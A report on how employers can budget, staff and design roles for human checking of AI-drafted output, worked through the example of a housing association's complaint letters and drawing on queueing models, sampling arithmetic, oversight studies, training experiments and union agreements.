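Having calculated 46.7 hours, the association may be tempted to schedule exactly that. But drafts don't arrive evenly, and some take much longer to check than others. In the simplest queueing model, drafts arrive at random, one reviewer checks them, and the checks vary in length. The average backlog, including the draft being checked, is

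use ÷ (1 − use)

where use is the share of the reviewer's available time that checking takes up. At 80% use, the backlog averages four drafts, and at 95% it averages 19. If each draft takes seven minutes, a new one waits an average of 28 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 13 minutes at 95%. At 100%, the backlog keeps growing, because the reviewer can't save up a quiet hour for a busy day.

For checking to fill 80% of the scheduled time, the association would schedule about 58 hours a week for its 46.7 hours of checking. At 95% it would schedule about 49, so the much shorter queue at 80% takes about nine more hours a week. Caseworkers can spend those extra hours on work that can wait. Several reviewers who share one queue also get through it faster than the formula predicts, but ten caseworkers who each check only their own drafts don't get this advantage.

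AI can make tasks wait longer even when it shortens the average task. *Queue & AI* gives an example with invented numbers, in which a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, most tasks need only a 30-minute review, but 15% come back for a long correction, so the average is 51 minutes. If doing all the work by hand would fill half the team's time, a task waits about 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it, because long corrections delay the tasks behind them. AI shortens the wait only when doing the work by hand would fill more than about 76% of the team's time. An employer therefore needs to record the time spent on corrections as well as first reviews.

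Data from software teams also suggest that queues grow. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software analytics and so has a commercial interest in such measurements. As teams moved from low to high AI use, the median review took more than five times as long, and the wait for a first review roughly doubled. These are elapsed times, so they don't show how long people spent reading. They also can't show whether AI caused the change.

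A queue can also lead reviewers to skip checks, so an employer should decide in advance what to do when it gets too long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. Above that limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. The association could, for example, stop producing routine summaries whenever more than ten letters are waiting.

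### Producing less to check

An employer can also reduce the number of AI outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that this works better in the long run than adding reviewers. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with it for only 2.6 years, whereas a limit on volume slows the growth. In 2026, the research archive arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

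*Flow-by-Flow* concerns institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and courts. An employer has more control over how much its own tools produce, but limiting that output can create other work. If the association let the tool draft only 300 of the 400 letters, checking would fall to 35 hours, but writing the other 100 by hand at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours. Limits make more sense for outputs that nobody would have written without AI, such as a summary of every phone call.

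Shorter outputs help too, especially when people check only part of a document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a partial check proves when it finds no errors. If a report contains ten factual claims and two are false, someone who checks five at random will miss both 22% of the time. If the report has 80 claims, still with two false, the same check will miss both 88% of the time.

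Suppose half of all such reports are sound and the other half each contain two false claims. A reviewer would have to check five claims in a ten-claim report, or 40 in an 80-claim report, and find no false ones for the report to be 80% likely to be sound. Bańka and Chudziak therefore advise organisations to check more claims as reports get longer, or to limit the length of reports. In their tests, they used claims from existing datasets, chose which ones to check at random and assumed that checkers made no mistakes. An experienced surveyor would do better than random selection by checking the claim about asbestos first.

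### A second AI system as first reader

A second AI system can read every draft and pass the doubtful ones to a person. The table compares this with the other options for the association's 400 letters and 20 errors. The figures for the second AI system are invented, and every row assumes that human checks catch all errors.

| Approach | Checking hours a week | Errors that go out unchecked |
|---|---|---|
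| Check all 400 drafts | 46.7 | None |
| Check 100 high-risk drafts and 10% of the rest, with errors spread evenly | 15.2 | 13.5 |
| The same, with 14 of the errors in high-risk drafts | 17.9 | 5.4 |
| AI flags 80 drafts containing 15 of the errors, and staff check those and 10% of the rest | 16.4 | 4.5 |
| Let AI draft only 300 letters, and check them all | 35.0, plus 50 hours of writing | None in the AI drafts |

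On these numbers, an AI reader does slightly better than good risk tiers, but the result depends on how many errors it flags. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has tried the idea on a large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which scores the risk of each code change, has an AI model read it and runs automated checks. A change from an approved automated source can go live without human review if it passes every stage.

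Meta also sets a fixed daily limit, of up to 2,000, on the number of changes that each set of instructions for its main AI coding tool can put through RADAR. Each set must have a 60-day record with no serious incidents. By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released about 331,000.

Developers reversed changes reviewed by RADAR a third as often as other changes, and production incidents occurred a fiftieth as often. But RADAR's rules favour changes that are already low-risk, so these figures would look good even if the AI reader added nothing. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe the evidence as observational. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a length of time can't fall by more than 100%. The study does show that a large company can remove a lot of human reading without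 an obvious rise in failures.

An AI reader may not reliably catch letters that leave something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at noticing missing information, and five kinds of remedy didn't make them reliable enough to use on single notes. The paper cites a separate study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

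An AI reviewer's thoroughness can also depend on what it is told about the error rate. Lijo had an AI reviewer check business briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the correct rate, it let none through. An employer that writes "the drafts are usually fine" in the instructions could get a much weaker check.

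The AI model with the highest accuracy on general tests may not be the best reader either. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, choosing a reviewer by auditing its results on the actual task gave answers 2.94 percentage points more accurate than choosing the model that was most accurate working alone. Choosing by audit made no difference on a set of numerical reports. The association could test a few AI readers on 200 old letters with known errors and count the errors each one misses.

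### Are there real budgets to copy?

Published budgets for checking AI output are rare, and they vary too much to give a general staffing ratio. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that an organisation using high-risk AI would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. At an assumed labour cost of €40 an hour, that pays for two and a half to four hours a week, less than a tenth of what the complaints team needs. The estimate predates today's drafting tools, and the amount depends on how the AI is used.

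The UK government has published checking times for Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Think Digital Partners (2025) report that experts spent 22 hours checking its work on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read every response and presumably checked the themes or a sample.

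Reviewers took a median of 23 seconds to check each individual response to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. They left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. At 23 seconds each, 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours, more than 14 times the time spent on the water review. Either amount of time could be right, depending on whether a mistake in one response matters or only the overall pattern does.

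Human review of the output from the Department for Transport's tool takes one to five hours per consultation question, Highways Magazine reports. Reviewers spend that time on themes, so it doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of responses. These figures are useful examples of what to measure, but an employer that copied them for complaint letters would get the wrong number of hours.

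### Timing checks without rushing people

Caseworkers may reasonably worry that a manager who times their checks will use the results against them, which would reward checking less. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft. One finds and fixes two wrong figures in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six. Judged on time alone, the second analyst looks far more productive.

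Time allowances affect how people review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An employer that turned the six-minute average into a target could expect its reviewers to check less and approve more faulty output.

Research on timing AI checks is hard to find, but electronic monitoring at work has been studied widely. A 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples by Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less intrusive. The studies predate most AI checking, but they suggest that permanently timing individuals would reduce goodwill towards the association and bring it little benefit.

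Employers can record checking time in several ways. A timesheet code takes little effort and can stay in place all year, but people fill in timesheets from memory. Software logs record when someone opened and approved a draft, but the time between can include a phone call, and the logs miss repairs made in a separate file. A two-week diary, in which caseworkers time their own checks, is more work but can cover both reading and repairs. The association could run one twice a year and after any major change to the tool, and give managers only team averages.

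An employer needs to measure the quality of the checking as well as the time it takes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long items wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour and how often reviewers override the system. It also recommends inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The association would have to tell staff about these tests in advance and make sure no planted error reached a tenant.

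Suppose the team catches 60% of planted errors when checks take six minutes and 85% when they take nine. With 20 real errors a week, the longer checks would catch about five more. An extra three minutes on each of 400 letters adds up to 20 hours a week, or four hours for each additional error caught, not counting the time to correct it. That may be too much for letters about dripping taps, but it would be worthwhile for a letter that could lead to a tenant losing their home.

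## How can checking be built into a role?

If the housing association's ten caseworkers read every AI draft, checking takes about 46.7 hours a week. The association has to choose who will do the checking, write the duty down and decide what those people will stop doing.

### What changed at more than twenty companies

In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied how more than twenty companies experimented with generative AI. Most were large employers in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The MIT-based research team interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers, and found people moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff now monitor a chatbot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves.

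Some of the checking predates AI. Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, had tried sending recordings of consultations abroad, where medical staff typed up notes for the doctor to review and approve. When it then tried using AI to type the notes, the doctor still had to review them. An employer that redesigns a role should therefore find out what people checked before it introduced the tool.

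One company avoided some checking by using a language model only to sort customers' questions into categories. A conventional program then sent a fixed reply for each category, so staff had no new wording to check, although the model could still choose the wrong category. The housing association could do the same for letters that only acknowledge a complaint.

Jobs supervising machines vary widely. Armstrong and Shah point out that people generally regard operating a nuclear plant as interesting and well paid, while factory machine operators often earn less and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range in work with generative AI, from tedious reviewing to skilled troubleshooting, and think employers can largely decide which kind they create.

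The study covers established companies in the first three years of the technology, and the researchers saw no significant layoffs or changes to the structure of work. Google helped fund the study. The companies could comment on the findings but had no editorial control. Armstrong and Shah did not compare employers that wrote checking into people's roles with employers that didn't, so their advice on job design is based on interviews and older research into automation.

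### Who should do the checking?

The simplest choice is to leave checking with the people who use the tool, because they know the work. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used AI to help assemble applications for drug approval. Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice could do that job with help from trusted human experts but not from AI, because a novice couldn't tell whether the AI's text was reliable.

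Experiments support this up to a point. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, they all rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers got about 20% right, and even very experienced ones got only 45.5%.

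Caseworkers who check their own letters are judging drafts they asked for, and their letters target competes with the checking. A rota could separate letter-writing from checking, with two of the ten caseworkers checking the whole team's drafts each week and each person's turn coming every five weeks. The checkers would have no stake in getting a particular letter out, and nobody would face a long run of checking. For a similar reason, European Union rules normally limit airport staff who screen a continuous stream of X-ray images to 20 minutes before a break from the screen.

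The drawback of a rota is that the checker doesn't know the case. If looking into an unfamiliar complaint adds two minutes per draft, checking 400 drafts takes 60 hours instead of 46.7. The two people on duty would each spend 30 hours checking and have seven left for other work, so colleagues would have to take over most of their cases that week. Standards might also vary depending on who is on duty, as they did among the tutors who disagreed about what their learning assistant should do.

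The association could instead create a dedicated post, so that the cost of checking appears in the budget as a salary. A specialist would have no letters target to meet and could learn how the tool tends to behave. The work would take 60 hours a week, which comes to nearly two full-time posts with cover for leave. The added time is much less than that, because the change would free 46.7 hours of caseworkers' time. The remaining 13.3 hours would be spent getting to know unfamiliar cases.

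A bigger objection is that the job would probably be repetitive. At nine minutes a draft, including repairs, a full-time checker would get through about 49 drafts a day, and the university tutors found even five chats a week repetitive. A specialist who never speaks to tenants would also lose touch with the work, and might not know that a particular contractor often records visits that didn't happen. Caseworkers might also read their drafts less carefully, knowing that somebody else will check them.

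For a team of ten, a mix of self-checking and second readings looks best. Caseworkers would check their own routine letters, and a colleague on a rota would give a second reading to the 100 letters a week that concern evictions, compensation or safety. At eight minutes each, the second readings would add about 13 hours a week. A dedicated post makes more sense where the outputs are numerous and similar, and where the employer can give the specialist other work. These are judgements based on evidence about expertise and boredom, since researchers have mostly studied how people check, not how employers should divide the checking.

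### Doing the AI's work again

People who move from doing a task to overseeing it may carry on doing the task. This was the main finding of the four workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The researchers asked 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had marked student work before to oversee an AI marker. Most marked the answers themselves and then compared their marks with the AI's. One said they knew they were supposed to oversee the system but "reverted to old habits of grading exams".

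They also felt that they would be responsible for any remaining mistakes, and were willing to finish the task in the evening or at the weekend. Job creep could begin this way even with a fairly short list of duties. A caseworker who felt equally responsible might rewrite every letter in their own style, and the association would neither save time nor have an accurate record of how long checking takes.

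When the groups designed their own software, two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it encouraged people to go through every one. One of the two also separated finding errors from fixing them. A caseworker could do the same by marking faulty drafts in one sitting and correcting them in another. This should make it harder to slip from checking into rewriting, though an urgent letter might wait longer to be corrected.

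The researchers turned their findings into twelve points for designers to consider, grouped under the five headings of the SMART model. The last column of the table shows the points adapted to the caseworker's job.

| Quality of the work | Points to consider | What the housing association could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | Mix checking with calls to tenants, and start with the letters where a mistake would do most harm |
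| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the role; feedback | Keep a list of the tool's usual errors, write down what a check includes, and report which errors got through |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Let caseworkers decide when to check and which drafts to read first |
| Relational | Contact with peers, with the people affected and with the AI | Discuss odd drafts at team meetings, keep caseworkers in touch with tenants, and be wary of a tool with a friendly persona |
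| Tolerable | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflict between roles | Limit the drafts per person per day, and suspend the letters target during checking hours |

Some of these aims conflict. Telling overseers how many drafts they have left unread gives them feedback, but it may push them back into reading everything. Closer contact with the people affected can make the work more meaningful but also harder to stop. The researchers wrote the twelve points for software, and they accept that some problems require changing the job itself, for instance by having supervisors assign no more than people can manage.

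Twelve people who tried the task for 20 minutes can show how newcomers approach oversight, but not how they would approach it after a year. The workshops also didn't test whether following the twelve points helps people catch more errors.

### What belongs in the job description

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as primarily an organisational problem, ahead of software. Overseers should know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases where the system was wrong. They should be able to see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding the system should not harm their careers where managers judge them on volume. An employer could write most of this into a job description, as in the following example for the caseworker.

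| | Before the tool | After a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Investigate complaints and write replies | Investigate complaints. Check each AI-drafted reply against the repair file and the policy it cites, then correct it, reject it or write a new one |
| Limits | None stated | The caseworker's own letters, plus second readings when on the rota. Not testing the tool or correcting colleagues' AI documents |
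| Time | 37 hours, 40 letters a week | 37 hours, including six for checking. Rota duty earns extra time. The target stays at 40 until the team has timed its checks again |
| Authority | Signs own letters | May reject any draft, even if the letter is then late. Rejections don't count against the caseworker in appraisals |
| Escalation | Team leader, for disputed complaints | Team leader, the same day, for any doubt about a high-risk letter. The team leader can suspend the tool |
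| Grade | Set when the post was created | Reviewed after a three-month trial, with checking included |

The limits keep the job from expanding again. Without them, a caseworker who is good at spotting errors will soon be correcting the surveyors' summaries as well. The CIPD, the UK's professional body for human resources, advises employers to set norms for how much checking is reasonable and to watch whether people are spending more time on it.

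The six hours are each caseworker's share of the 58 that the association would schedule to keep queues short. Forty letters used to take 20 hours to write by hand, so the tool still frees about 14 hours after checking. The association can fill those 14 hours with other work as long as it sets aside the six for checking first. In other jobs, the people who check the output save no time. If caseworkers had to correct the surveyors' summaries, the tool would save time only for the surveyors and would add to the caseworkers' work. The employer would then have to take another duty away from the caseworkers or hire someone.

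Giving the caseworker authority to reject drafts also adds to staff costs. If the caseworker rejects two drafts a week and writes both letters by hand, that takes an hour, which the plan has to allow for. The team leader also needs time to respond when a caseworker raises a doubt, or the caseworker will learn to stop asking.

Describing the duty doesn't ensure that people carry it out. Armstrong and Shah note that a worker may be tempted to pass off AI output as careful work, because nobody is likely to trace an error back to them. They suggest random checks, as in airport security, where extra screenings help keep staff attentive. A team leader could recheck a few letters each week. These rechecks are fairer to caseworkers who have enough time to check than to those who don't.

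The effect of checking on a job's grade is hard to predict. Many public employers use job evaluation, in which a panel scores each post on a list of factors and the total decides the pay band. The UK's National Health Service, for example, scores 16 factors, including knowledge, mental effort and freedom to act. Checking AI drafts might raise a caseworker's score for mental effort. But the score for communication could fall if the panel thinks the job no longer requires much writing skill.

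A review might therefore leave the grade unchanged or even lower it, so the association should agree beforehand that nobody's pay will fall. If the score stays the same, the caseworker has a good claim to the hours for checking but a weak claim to a pay rise. Someone who approves other people's AI output or can shut a system down has a stronger claim to a higher grade, because they have taken on what used to be a supervisor's responsibility.

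### Does training make people better checkers?

Employers in the EU must take steps to support AI literacy, and training is usually the cheapest part of a new role. Surveys of who has had training, or who needs it, can't show whether it works. For example, the CIPD cites research in which many organisations believed that fewer than a third of their staff had the digital skills they needed, but this measures employers' opinions. Experiments are a better guide to whether a course helps people find errors in AI output, such as a wrong date.

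A short text on its own seems an unreliable way to teach people to check AI output. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian school students on eight maths puzzles, shown with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the others read only a brief introduction.

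Students who had read the fuller text accepted an average of 1.9 of the four wrong answers, compared with 2.2 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected an average of 1.5 of the four right answers, compared with 0.8, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A caseworker who rejects a good draft has to write the letter by hand.

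Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. One of those texts specifically warned that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that AI literacy teaching helped students regulate their use of a language model in a science task. Neither group of students was checking letters as a job, so the results may not carry over to an office.

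Another approach is to teach people where a particular model tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose 30 of the association's 400 weekly drafts mention more than one repair visit, and ten of those 30 contain an error. The team has 20 errors a week in all, so coverage is 50%. The error ratio is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, which is the threshold Stringham and colleagues used. "Look twice at letters about several visits" would be a useful lesson because it is easy to remember and covers half of the errors.

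In their user study, teaching people such patterns helped them predict when the model would be wrong, but it did not make people and the model more accurate together. Stringham and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because someone may know not to trust an answer and still be unable to work out the right one. A caseworker who distrusts a draft must know the policy well enough to write the letter themselves.

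The lessons can also go out of date. On one set of school maths problems, an older model had five kinds of problem that met the threshold, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. A newer model had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. If that is typical, a better tool makes fewer but more scattered errors, and checkers who rely on a list of known weaknesses will catch a smaller share of them.

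People can still be misled by AI errors after long training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For one group, researchers put deliberate errors into half of the suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for its reasoning, against 84.9% for the other, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course narrowed the gap.

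These experiments tested judgement, and evidence that training reduces strain is even scarcer. The closest evidence is the Boston Consulting Group survey, in which fatigue was lower among workers whose managers supported them. According to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), the risk was also lower where teams used AI together. Both findings are correlations, and neither comes from a test of a training course. On this evidence, the association should spend its training time on real drafts with known errors and repeat the exercise when the tool changes. It should not cut checking hours just because everyone has attended the training.

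### What unions have secured

Workers can also negotiate over the design of their roles, although few agreements cover AI yet. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* cites a December 2024 report on service-sector unions in 32 European countries. It found that 20% of the unions had an agreement that addressed AI, and 42% were discussing or negotiating over it.

Recent deals have mostly given workers a say over AI and limited its use. In December 2025, Australia's Fair Work Commission approved an agreement between the publisher Private Media and the journalists' union. According to Mondaq's *Landmark agreement restricts AI use*, the agreement bars the company from replacing editorial staff with AI, requires human oversight and obliges the company to consult journalists before introducing AI tools.

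In the US, the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente agreed with an alliance of unions to include workers' views in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

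Agreements that give checkers a set number of hours or a higher job grade are hard to find. A clause that requires human oversight protects readers and patients, and may protect jobs, but it also adds checking work. If the agreement doesn't mention staffing, a journalist could have the same number of articles to write and many AI summaries to approve as well. Most laws on human review don't mention staffing either.

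OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining* reproduces the closest thing to a pay clause, a clause on generative AI from the Writers Guild of America's contract with Hollywood studios. Under the guild's 2023 agreement, a studio that gave a writer an AI-generated script to work on had to pay the minimum for a new script, not the lower minimum for a rewrite. Translators who correct machine drafts at reduced rates have no such protection. The guild could win this partly because its contract already set separate fees for writing and rewriting, which a salaried caseworker's contract does not.

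Agreements can also be enforced after they are broken. The union at the news company Politico challenged AI products that had published inaccurate material without adequate editorial review, and an arbitrator found that management had broken their agreement. An Allwork.Space opinion article on the case argues that even employers without a union should answer the questions a contract would require them to address, including how productivity gains will affect staffing, pay and workload. WageIndicator's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Collective Bargaining Agreements* includes clauses on training and human oversight that negotiators can use as a starting point.

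Many employers have resisted AI clauses. Two large public-sector unions in Ontario are seeking them, and an arbitration ruling there shows how reluctant employers are, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

### Writing roles for tools that keep changing

Employers' main argument against negotiating over AI is that it is too soon. Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, reports that employers in British Columbia have refused to negotiate on the grounds that nobody knows what AI is yet and "it's moving too fast". Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of the province's federation of unions and represents some film and theatre workers there, replies that film and theatre contracts in the province have included AI protections for years. The example shows that an employer can sign a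 clause about AI before the technology settles down, but the clause may not fit afterwards.

The employers' concern about cost is reasonable. A new job description takes meetings, consultation and perhaps a grading panel, and the tool may change before the panel sits. A dedicated checker could have little to do if next year's model makes very few mistakes. Strict limits can also make people less helpful. A caseworker might refuse to glance at a colleague's draft because it isn't in the job description. Many AI projects also don't last. At one insurance company in the MIT study, staff proposed more than 300 uses of AI in 2023 and only about 30 went live, so rewriting roles for all of them would have wasted a great deal of time.

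An employer can avoid most of this waste by waiting until a tool leaves its pilot stage before redesigning the role. The redesign then takes little time compared with the checking itself. If ten caseworkers each spend five hours on the redesign and a manager spends 20, the total is 70 hours, about as much as the team spends on checking in a week and a half.

The association can also use the job description for the terms that are likely to last: the duty to check, the right to reject a draft and the route for escalation. The hours, the target and the list of high-risk letters are more likely to change, so they can go in a dated schedule that managers and staff revise every six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model. If the tool improves and checks get shorter, managers and staff can return the spare hours to other work.

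A trial period helps only if everyone knows what happens when it ends. If it lapses without a decision, the caseworkers will keep checking but may lose their protected hours, which is job creep again. The association could agree to keep the hours until both sides have reviewed the results. It should also choose ordinary users for the trial. A property company in the MIT study first tested its AI tools with its best brokers, which didn't work, partly because less experienced brokers needed different things from the tools.

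The trial should measure more than time. Armstrong and Shah suggest asking how the tool affects quality and rework, and what other tasks it creates. To measure strain, they point to the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental workload that caseworkers could fill in before the trial and at the end.

*How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), from Canada's Institute for Work & Health, sets out when to ask such questions. It divides the life of an AI system into seven stages: defining its purpose, gathering data, training it, testing it, introducing it, monitoring it and retiring it. An employer that buys a finished drafting tool has little influence over the data or the training, but it can act at the other stages.

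At the first stage, the institute recommends assessing how the system will affect workers' jobs, designing it with them and making sure they can keep up with any pace it sets. During testing, workers should be able to report errors. When the system goes live, they should know why the employer is using it, how to raise concerns and how to spot its faults. Health and safety staff, managers or an AI committee should then watch for new hazards, which for the housing association would include growth in checking time.

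*Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle* (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) offers a first attempt at a framework, drawn from existing literature. It does not test whether employers that follow the framework have healthier staff. The framework covers AI in general, from factory systems to chatbots, so it has little detail on checking text.

Its last stage is easy to forget when writing a job description. If the association drops the tool, the 40 letters will again take 20 hours a week to write, and the caseworkers will need back the 14 hours that the association gave to other duties. The institute advises training workers for whatever replaces the system, including a return to manual work. Some caseworkers may have joined after the tool arrived and never written a complaint letter from scratch.
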